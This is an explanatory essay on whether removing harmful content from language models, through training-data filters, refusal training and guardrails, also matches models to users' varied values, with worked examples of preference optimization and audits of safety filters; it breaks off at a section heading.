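# Does removing harmful content leave language models aligned with their users' values?

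## What removing harmful content and matching users' values mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that a developer has trained further to answer requests. Because the models learn from text people wrote, much of it on the web, they can produce abuse, private information or instructions for violence. Harm removal is any step developers take to prevent this, whether deleting harmful text before training, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or screening its inputs and outputs.

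Alignment is a broader aim than removing harmful content. It usually means making an AI system act in accordance with human values, though writers differ over what a value is and whose values they mean. People can easily read a developer's progress in removing harmful content as progress on alignment in this broader sense. How much removing harmful content improves alignment depends first on what each step of training does.

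### How developers make an assistant

The first stage is pretraining. Developers start with a network whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are random, and adjust them to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. In November 2026, the company Reflection introduced Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. The model has learned a great deal, but it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer.

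The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the base model example requests with good replies and train it to produce similar replies. This teaches it the general form of an answer.

Preference optimization then makes some acceptable replies more likely than others. It needs preference data, which are records of which of two or more replies to the same request a person or another model judged better. In the standard version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting far from where it started. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization, works from the compared pairs without a separate reward model; the developers of Instella-MoE used it between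 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.)

In practice, developers don't always follow this order. They repeat the stages with new data, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that they often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The guide describes preference tuning as the stage that gives a model its taste. This matters here because a program can't check a response to a request for comfort or advice, so somebody has to judge it by taste.

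### Where harm removal enters

Developers can remove harmful content at three points, the earliest of which is in the training text. A pretraining filter uses a word list or classifier to delete text before the model learns from it. For Beam, Reflection removed sexually explicit and similar material and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It put off detection tailored to individual harms until future models.

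The second point comes after the base model is trained, when developers teach it to refuse harmful requests but not requests that only look harmful. Reflection gave a model its written safety policy, had it draft several replies to each request, and discarded drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused benign ones. The remaining drafts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, as part of the 1.6 per cent of the alignment data that concerned safety. Reinforcement learning followed, using a mixture with five harmful requests for every harmless one.

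The guardrail, a separate classifier around the finished model, comes last. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) distinguish filters that inspect the user's prompt before it reaches the model from filters that inspect the output before it reaches the user.

When Reflection scored Beam's safety training, the model passed only if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused or steered away from a harmful one. On a similar test, the finished model refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. During reinforcement learning, correct refusals rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms while answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5 per cent, though a later stage recovered most of that drop. All of these figures measure whether the model answered, so two quite different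 answers to the same harmless request earn the same mark.

Reflection graded the content of harmless answers in a separate exercise. Five people compared each pair of replies and rated them on nine attributes, including safety, correctness, coverage, focus, clarity and tone. The label for each pair was the average of the ratings from the three people who agreed most. None of the attributes measured whether a reply suited the rater's own moral or religious outlook, although a rater's overall choice could reflect it.

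### Values, preferences and interests

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) print replies from models they trained in different ways to a user asking whether organic food is better and healthier than genetically modified food. One reply cites the scientific consensus that modified crops are safe and that the differences in nutrition are negligible. Another is written from the viewpoint of a shopper on a budget, for whom conventional produce is better value for the family. In a third, organic food represents a connection to the land and respect for the natural order.

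From here on, a value is something a person holds important, such as thrift or reverence for nature. A preference is narrower and refers only to which of the replies the person picks. An interest is what is in fact good for the person, here their health and their household finances. The three often coincide, which is why people use the words loosely, but they can differ. A shopper who cares about the land may pick the budget reply because it is the clearest of the three. Learning that organic produce costs twice as much might change which reply the shopper picks without changing the value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes much the same distinction between preferences and values. It ties preferences to a person's current understanding of the options and treats values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else.

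In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. Revealed preferences are a poor guide for three reasons: people choose things that harm them, such as through addiction or ignorance; they have preferences about how others should live; and those who have had little may lower their expectations to match. Interests are also a poor guide, because theft can serve a person's interests even though they aren't entitled to steal. Gabriel favours values but concedes that in practice a system could only follow people's beliefs about value. Here, "value" refers to those beliefs.

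The distinction between preferences and values affects how to interpret the evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers have relied heavily on preferences, and warns that a person may click on something that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. A study that records which replies people choose therefore measures their preferences directly, but their values can only be inferred. A questionnaire measures values more directly, but is weaker evidence of which reply the same person would want at a given moment.

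### One user and many users

Matching one person's values is also a different task from matching a population's. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment researchers have tended to think about a single human operator. But an assistant can have millions of users, who disagree with one another about values.

In an invented case, 60 per cent of users favour the scientific reply about food, 40 per cent favour the one about nature, and the assistant has no information about which kind of user is asking. If it always gives the scientific reply, 60 per cent of users get the reply they favour and the rest never do. If it gives the scientific reply 60 per cent of the time and the other reply 40 per cent of the time, its answers match the population exactly, but the chance that a given user gets the favoured reply falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. A closer match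 to the population can therefore mean that fewer users get the reply they favour. Only a model with information about the particular user can both match the population and serve its members well.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

A model that produces no harmful content avoids forbidden answers. To match its users' values, it must also choose the answers they would want from among the permitted ones. A model can do the first without the second. For example, a model that refuses every request is harmless but of no use to anyone.

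The food example is more instructive because the model answers the request. All three replies are permitted under current safety methods. A pretraining filter for sexual or abusive text would not target them, refusal training would accept them, and a guardrail for dangerous content would not block them. A model that gave every user the scientific reply would have a clean safety record but still disappoint the user who asked out of concern for the natural order. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement in practice. When they showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday requests with contrasting replies, the choices varied widely within every country.

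A model can also match its users' values without avoiding harmful content, since some users want harmful things. Where a developer draws the boundary of harm depends on values too, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. But once the developer has drawn it, the boundary still leaves open how the model behaves within what is allowed.

### "Helpful, honest, harmless" and the case that it became too narrow

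One definition of alignment from 2021 covers both claims. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), written at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want from an assistant. A helpful assistant would make a clear attempt at the task, ask for missing details and, ideally, redirect an ill-informed request. An honest one would give accurate information with the right degree of confidence. A harmless one would avoid offence and discrimination, decline to aid dangerous acts and take care with sensitive advice.

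Askell and colleagues, who proposed the formula, did not think it settled whose values count. In an appendix, they defined alignment more generally as how far two agents agree in ranking outcomes. They noted that this left open whether the rankings should express preferences, wellbeing or ethics, whether they should belong to users, developers or humanity, and how to combine them when they conflict. They thought it very likely that no single AI system could be maximally aligned with any two different people.

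Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes earlier work in which crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate exercises. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. That earlier work, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raises a general concern that such techniques might align models only "on the surface", and that other tendencies might appear in subtler contexts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' own documents, found that helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness were the basis of every document it examined. Under harmlessness, it listed two things to promote, politeness and representation, and more than a dozen to prevent, including toxic language, sexual content, cyberattacks and weapons.

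*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, argued that removing harmful content was too narrow a goal. It sorted alignment goals into three levels. At the lowest, a model carries out instructions. At the next, it also satisfies generic human preferences, such as well-organized and inoffensive answers, which it learns from people's feedback without anyone stating the criteria. At the highest, it follows explicit principles about what is good and bad. The survey placed "helpful, honest, harmless" at the highest level but criticized it as somewhat heuristic, with no settled priority when the three parts conflict, and often spelled out in rules written by a small number of researchers.

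In a companion paper, *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) argued that many studies reduce values to a list of known risks, such as discrimination, insults and breaches of privacy, and that such a list adapts badly to new situations and changing norms. They proposed instead to score each reply on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, achievement and hedonism. For each value, a reply scores 1 if it supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. Researchers can use these scores to describe how two harmless replies differ, which they can't do with a list of risks. However, the 5,000 replies in the dataset answered prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe behaviour, so they reveal little about requests like the one about food.

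The criticism also applies more to the practice than to the original formula, in which helpfulness was supposed to cover people's best interests. Some later critics would keep "helpful, honest and harmless". *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) proposes only that developers weigh the three differently in different contexts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that alignment research often leaves "values" undefined and hardly addresses whose they are. Gabriel had anticipated the general worry in 2020 by separating a minimalist aim, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the best scheme. He thought a system could meet the minimalist aim and still be a long way from what people truly desire.

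### The question

These are arguments that a gap could exist. Determining whether it does, and how large it is, requires evidence and a precise definition. The residual divergence is the difference between the permitted answers a model gives by default after harm removal and those a reference population favours, on requests that have more than one permitted answer. Default answers are those the model gives when the user has not told it which values or viewpoint to adopt. The reference population is the people whose judgments serve as the standard. The divergence could be zero, and its size will depend on how researchers measure it and on which population they choose, which is itself disputed. A further, causal question is whether harm removal widens the divergence, narrows it or leaves it unchanged.

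Whether users can evade a filter is a separate question from whether the model matches their values. Evasion is a current problem, and Ball and colleagues proved that for some models no efficient prompt filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from benign ones. But even a filter that nobody could evade would pass all three replies about organic food, and a model's ordinary answers could suit its users very well even if some users could evade its filter.

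## What a harm filter can change in theory, and how divergence is measured

Suppose that many people send an assistant the same request, and that its possible replies fall into a few kinds. The model gives a reply of kind y with probability M(y), and a share U(y) of users favour that kind. A perfect guardrail on the output would block every harmful reply and nothing else, and the model would generate a new reply after each block. Real guardrails miss some harmful replies and block some harmless ones, but the perfect case sets a limit on how much any output filter can improve the match between a model and its users.

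### A perfect filter keeps the proportions

Let h be the share of the model's replies that are harmful. The filter reduces their probability to zero and scales up the rest so that the total is still 1. Writing F(y) for the filtered model:

F(y) = M(y) / (1 − h) if y is permitted, and F(y) = 0 if y is harmful.

Filtering divides the probability of every permitted reply by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. If the model gave reply A twelve times as often as reply C before filtering, it still does afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but is otherwise free to behave normally.

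Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result of filtering the "filtered model". It is the closest model to the original that never produces a forbidden output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities). A perfect output filter therefore makes the smallest change that removes the harm. It keeps the original proportions of the permitted outputs, which is an advantage only if those proportions suited users.

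### How far the distance can fall

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between M(y) and U(y). It also equals the sum of the shortfalls, U(y) − M(y), over all replies that the model gives less often than users want. This second form makes the effect of a filter easier to see. The two forms are equal because M and U each sum to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall.

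If users want no harmful replies, all the shortfalls are among permitted replies. The filter never lowers the share of a permitted reply, so none of these shortfalls can grow and the distance cannot rise. The filter has only h of probability to redistribute, so the shortfalls can shrink by at most h in total. If the distance was D before filtering, it is between D − h and D afterwards.

Here is an invented case with three permitted replies:

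| | A | B | C | Harmful | Distance from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies users favour | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Model before filtering | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.400 |
| After a perfect filter | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.367 |
| After a filter that also blocks C | 0.706 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 | 0.406 |

Before filtering, B falls short of its share among users by 0.05 and C by 0.35, so the distance is 0.400. The perfect filter frees 0.10 of probability, but two thirds of it goes to A, which the model already gave too often, and only the remaining third reduces the distance. The distance would fall by the full h only if the filtered shares matched the users' shares exactly, which would mean that harmful replies were the only thing wrong with the model. A reply that the model never gave stays at zero no matter how much the filter removes.

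When h is small, a filter can reduce the distance only slightly. If a model gives a harmful reply to an ordinary request one time in a thousand, a perfect filter can lower the distance on that request by at most 0.001.

The result depends on its assumptions. If some users want replies that the developer classes as harmful, removing them can raise the distance. If the guardrail shows a refusal message instead of letting the model try again, the distance in the example stays at 0.400, because the 10 per cent of replies that were harmful become refusals, which no user wants either. If the filter also blocks C, the distance rises to 0.406 and can't fall below 0.40, whatever the model does with A and B, because 40 per cent of users prefer C.

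### Equal distances, unequal damage

Total variation distance weights every mismatch equally, which is a serious limitation for judging harm removal. An excess of 0.10 in instructions for violence adds as much to the distance as an excess of 0.10 in replies about food prices. Suppose that in the example a harmful reply does 100 times as much damage as a surplus reply of kind A. The damage is then 0.10 × 100 + 0.30 × 1, or 10.3, before filtering and about 0.37 after the perfect filter. The filter prevents 96 per cent of the damage but reduces the distance by only 8 per cent.

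The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but few people would set it to 1. A large remaining distance is therefore not evidence that a filter has failed to remove harmful content.

### Why refusal training can also shift permitted replies

An output filter doesn't change the model's parameters, but refusal training does. Because the same parameters produce every reply, training a model to refuse one request can change how it responds to another. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested how the wording of refusals in the training examples affects this. When the examples used 15 different phrasings of the refusal instead of one stock phrase, with the same explanations attached, the models answered more harmless requests that look harmful. They answered even more when the examples contained the explanation without a refusal statement. The test measured only whether the models answered, so it doesn't show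 whether the wording also affects which permitted answer they choose.

Dymetman's analysis suggests how the choice among permitted answers could shift too. If the only reward is a pass or a fail, a model that always repeats one permitted reply scores as well as one that spreads its replies over everything permitted. A penalty for moving away from the starting model favours the filtered model, at least in principle. But a language model often cannot represent the filtered model exactly, and it can easily learn to repeat a few safe outputs instead. When the penalty is weak, a small gain in the pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety.

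Dymetman showed this on a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 were valid. As the penalty weakened, almost every output became valid, but more than 99 per cent of them were the same sequence. The model's total variation distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, although a model of the same design could have reached about 0.37.

Dymetman offers this only as a qualitative prediction for full-sized models. The work also concerns rewards for correct answers rather than safe ones, but the pass mark that Reflection used in Beam's safety training has the same form. When developers combine such a mark with rewards for quality, those rewards will also influence which permitted replies the model still gives.

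### The starting model stays in the formula

Preference optimization changes the proportions among permitted replies on purpose. In the standard version, developers maximize the reward model's score r(y) minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model S. Korbak and colleagues give the best possible solution to that problem:

T(y) = S(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

T is the trained model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add to 1. Korbak and colleagues take S to be the base model, but in practice it is often a base model after supervised fine-tuning. The perfect filter is a special case of the formula where permitted replies have a reward of zero and harmful ones have a reward of minus infinity.

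S(y) remains as a factor however good the reward model is. Training multiplies the ratio of A to C by exp((r(A) − r(C)) / β). If the reward model scores A and C equally, A stays twelve times as common as C. C's score would have to exceed A's by about 2.8β to bring the ratio of A to C to the 0.30/0.40 users want.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that the starting model's bias persists after training even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose, in the example above, that the reward for each reply is the logarithm of the share of users who favour it. The trained model's probabilities are then proportional to S(y) × U(y)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model gives A 0.655 of the time and C only 0.073, and the distance is 0.355, little better than the filter achieved. With β at 0.1, the distance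 drops to 0.156. With β at 0.01, practically every reply is C and the distance is 0.600, which is worse than before training. Preference optimization can therefore reduce the distance far more than a filter can, or increase it, depending partly on β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They proved that if 80 per cent of people prefer one of two replies, and the starting model gives both equally often, a model trained with β at 0.1 gives the majority's reply 99.9999 per cent of the time. The same holds for direct preference optimization. Both results assume that training reaches its optimum. Developers may stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues think reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it.

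Both teams proposed a different penalty. Slocum and colleagues' penalty has a separate setting for variety, and at one value the model reproduces the population's shares, apart from the influence of the starting model. They got the best results between that value and the usual practice. One reason may be that some disagreement in preference data is noise, in which case leaning towards the majority helps.

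### One reward for people who disagree

A real reward model is imperfect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model can carry biases from its base model. It also learns from the pooled choices of many people, usually without information about who made which choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when raters disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks replies by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

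To see the effect, return to the three replies about organic food and suppose that:

- 40 per cent of users rank the scientific reply first, the budget reply second and the nature reply last;
- 40 per cent have exactly the reverse order;
- 20 per cent put the budget reply first, then the scientific one, then the nature one.

The budget reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average is 0.6, against 0.5 for the scientific reply and 0.4 for the nature reply. The reward model therefore scores the budget reply highest, although only a fifth of users put it first. With a small β, the assistant would nearly always give that reply. This is quite defensible as a compromise, but it matches what users favour poorly, with a distance close to 0.8.

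Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a less benign case. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading it and the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the reward model still ranks the information lower, because a comparison records which reply a person prefers but not by how much. The researchers proved that the ranking agrees with average benefit when disagreement is spread in the same way across all replies. They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the average from such comparisons alone.

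Harm removal can itself create hidden context. Anthropic's dataset, for example, combines data from separate helpfulness and harmlessness exercises. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to an ordinary request. The model trained on everything picked the more helpful reply 68.2 per cent of the time and preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by the low end of that range, reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4 per cent with little loss of helpfulness.

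In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much the average user can lose. They describe the single reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. In the worst case, the loss from optimizing for this user grows exponentially with how decisively people choose the replies they like better. An alternative method, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote, keeps the worst-case loss proportional to that decisiveness. Typical losses may be much smaller than these bounds.

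### Three targets for measurement

Distance from a population's shares is only one measure of divergence. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets a model might aim at when people disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, sets out the evidence each target requires.

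One target is Overton pluralism, which a model meets if its reply includes every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues named it after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani split the test into coverage, the share of the views people support that appear in the model's output, and validity, the share of the views in the output that people support. A test needs both because a model could get full coverage by listing every imaginable position.

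Another target is steerable pluralism, in which the model should answer faithfully from a perspective the user names. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a change in the answer is weak evidence that the model has done this, because it may have switched to a stereotype. The test is whether the answer moves closer to what people who hold the view think.

Distributional pluralism is the target behind the calculations above: the model should give each answer as often as the reference population does.

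A model can do well on one target and badly on another. In the worked example, blocking C raises the distance only from 0.400 to 0.406 but cuts coverage from all three views to two. The residual divergence concerns default behaviour, so it also leaves out how well a model follows a stated view. This ability matters because a user can easily correct a poor default in a model that follows viewpoint instructions well.

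Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani examined, 29 stated a target and named a real group of people as the standard. Some counted under more than one heading, giving 38 entries: 18 for matching shares, 16 for following a stated view and 4 for covering the range. There is therefore comparatively little evidence on the range of views, at least in this sample.

Matching shares is the easiest target to express as a number, but researchers need to measure and interpret that number carefully. They can estimate a model's shares from the probabilities it assigns to the options, from repeated sampling, or by asking it to state percentages, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. A small distance can also hide a missing answer. If people divide 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three answers and the model divides 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never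 gives the third answer, which one person in ten chose.

### Do users want a model to sample opinions?

Someone who asks a model whether organic food is worth the money probably doesn't want an opinion picked at random. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is sometimes undesirable, for instance when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They consider it crucial that a model give each answer as often as the population does when it stands in for that population, as when researchers test a survey on a model before giving the survey to people.

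The objection is right that a small distance does not guarantee satisfied users, as the earlier 60 to 40 split showed. Filtering can also increase the distance while giving users the reply they favour more often. In the worked example, a randomly chosen user gets that reply 27.5 per cent of the time before filtering, 30.6 per cent after the perfect filter, and 30 per cent after the filter that blocks C, which increases the distance.

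But the distance can be informative even if minimising it is not a design goal. For a model that always gives C, the distance of 0.60 is the share of users who favour something else. A model with information about each user can also achieve a good match without choosing answers at random.

Many assistants also avoid the choice by giving several views in one reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer replies typically do this already, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it directly. For such replies, coverage and validity are better measures than the distance. They are still incomplete, since a reply can include a view but give it too little weight, or give a fringe view too much.

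### A perfect average can hide large errors

A model can match a whole population while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. In the first group 80 per cent of people choose the first answer, and in the second 20 per cent do. The model reverses these shares, giving the first answer 20 per cent of the time to the first group and 80 per cent to the second. Across the whole population, both the people and the model choose the first answer half the time, so the distance between their answers is zero, but within each group it is 0.6.

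A model that ignored the groups and gave each answer half the time would also have an overall distance of zero, but its distance within each group would be only 0.3. Researchers can tell these two models apart only by measuring the groups separately. Those estimates are less certain because each group contains fewer respondents than the whole sample.

The same problem arises when judging filters. The filter that blocked C changed the overall distance by only 0.006. But users who favour A or B now get the reply they want more often than before filtering, while the 40 per cent of users who favour C, who used to get C one time in twenty, now never get it.

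## Audits of harm filters and of judgments of harm

Like the filter that also blocked reply C, real filters remove some permitted text. They also miss some harmful text. To count either kind of mistake, researchers need a standard for what is harmful, which they usually take from human readers. If those readers disagree, some of the filter's apparent errors reflect their disagreement about what is harmful.

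### What seven systems flag

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two filters are word lists. HateBase contains racist and misogynist slurs, and the Shutterstock list contains sexual vocabulary. The other two filters are classifiers. One comes from Dolma, a published recipe for preparing pretraining data, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which researchers released with a safety benchmark.

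The systems often disagreed. The audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two systems always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Among the filters, only the sexual word list agreed much with the guardrails, with kappas between 0.25 and 0.50. The list ignores context, so the guardrails may be reacting to the same words. They may also be detecting sexual content, which their developers designed them to do.

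The guardrails were also run on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each labelled between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent of them unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity or the representation of groups. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics, and flagging the latter could be criticised as censorship. None of the four filters covers breaches of privacy or copyright, so it isn't surprising that they missed them. A developer who used one of these filters before training and one of these guardrails afterwards would be applying two different definitions of harm.

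### Mentions of particular groups

Stranisci and colleagues then compared how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups of people. HateBERT flagged almost none of these sentences. The table gives the percentages for six of the systems.

| Sentences mentioning | HateBase | Shutterstock list | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
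| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 5.4 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |

The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The audit's figures are more mixed than its conclusion that every system flags marginalized groups too often. HateBase and Dolma flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

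This part of the audit included only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary web text. The 68.3 per cent of sentences about transgender people that Qwen3Guard flagged includes those it labelled "controversial", which the audit counted as unsafe. The selection may also have produced part of the gap, because the sexual word list flagged most of the sentences about transgender people and the guardrails tend to agree with that list.

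A higher rate is not necessarily an error either. If pornographic pages make up a larger share of the web text that mentions transgender people, an accurate detector of sexual content would flag that text more often too. Human judgments for each group could distinguish this explanation from bias, but the audit doesn't report them. Whatever the cause, a developer who deleted everything flagged in this sample would delete a larger share of the sentences about transgender people.

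The most extreme result was for Central America, where Llama Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of the sentences that mention the region or its people, against 26.2 per cent for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 per cent and the sexual word list 99.3 per cent, while Dolma flagged only 8.1 per cent. Rates close to 100 per cent are unlikely to reflect everything people write about a whole region. A few adult sites that repeat the same text would explain them better.

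The audit does not report how many sentences it tested from the region or how many pages they came from. HateBase's rate of 0.2 per cent implies more than 400 sentences, because even one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to a higher rate. But 400 sentences could come from a few pages, and the margins of error are calculated as if every sentence were independent. Without a count of the distinct pages, the figure is weak evidence of bias against the region.

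### What human readers would keep

Two linguistics students interning on the project read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged.

They wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical information. Dolma had flagged one of these, which explained how to examine a wart. They wanted to keep another 54 because they expressed political viewpoints. All three guardrails had flagged one of these, which accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for its voter drive. They would have removed 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and kept 22 others so that sex workers remain visible, although some of the adverts in the two groups are very similar.

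There are several reasons not to treat the 88.5 and 91.3 per cent as error rates:

- The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed. The rates therefore don't apply to everything that the systems flag.
- The students kept most things. They agreed on 85 per cent of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they removed sentences at similar rates, this implies that each would have removed only about one in six. The audit does not report how much of the unflagged text they would have kept, which is the natural comparison.
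- The question was whether to remove the text, and the researchers framed it as a trade-off between the costs of keeping and removing. A reader can think a sentence harmful and still want to keep it.
- Guardrails are meant for conversations, but here each one received a web sentence as if a user had typed it. An advert for cannabis sweets might be acceptable as training text but unacceptable as a reply to a teenager.

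Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass and accept that two people cannot represent the range of human judgments. The annotation shows that these systems flag some text that careful readers consider useful or see as legitimate opinion, but it cannot show how much such text they flag or what a model trained without it would do differently.

### How far people agree about harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built an earlier dataset to capture more of this range. In *DICES Dataset*, they noted that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation and then reduce their answers to a single label. For one part of DICES, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.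 In-house experts considered more than 40 per cent of the conversations benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme harm.

DICES kept every rating, so others could study the disagreement among raters. Which group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

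In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for requests whose harmfulness people disagree about. They had a language model rewrite 5,692 requests at 11 levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful), and selected 150 of the results, mostly from the middle of the scale. One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100.

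Disagreement was greatest from level 0.4 to 0.8. One disputed request asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The topic is grave, but a nurse or researcher might have good reason to ask. Requests rated as more harmful tended to involve harm to children, self-harm or crime. Features related to psychological and social harm predicted lower ratings.

The features of the request explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These shares depend on which requests were rated. If all the requests were obvious cases, the raters' traits would probably explain even less of the variation.

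People judge differently, even though their traits have small effects. When Li and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 a hundred of a person's own ratings, its predictions for new requests were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it saw average ratings instead. People therefore have fairly stable standards of their own, which age, politics and education only partly predict.

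WildGuard, a guardrail that labels requests safe or unsafe, had an average error of 40.3 points, no better than the 38.6 points from random guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a two-value label cannot express a rating of 50. But WildGuard's underlying probabilities were only slightly better, with an average error of 36.4 points.

### Culture and individual judgment

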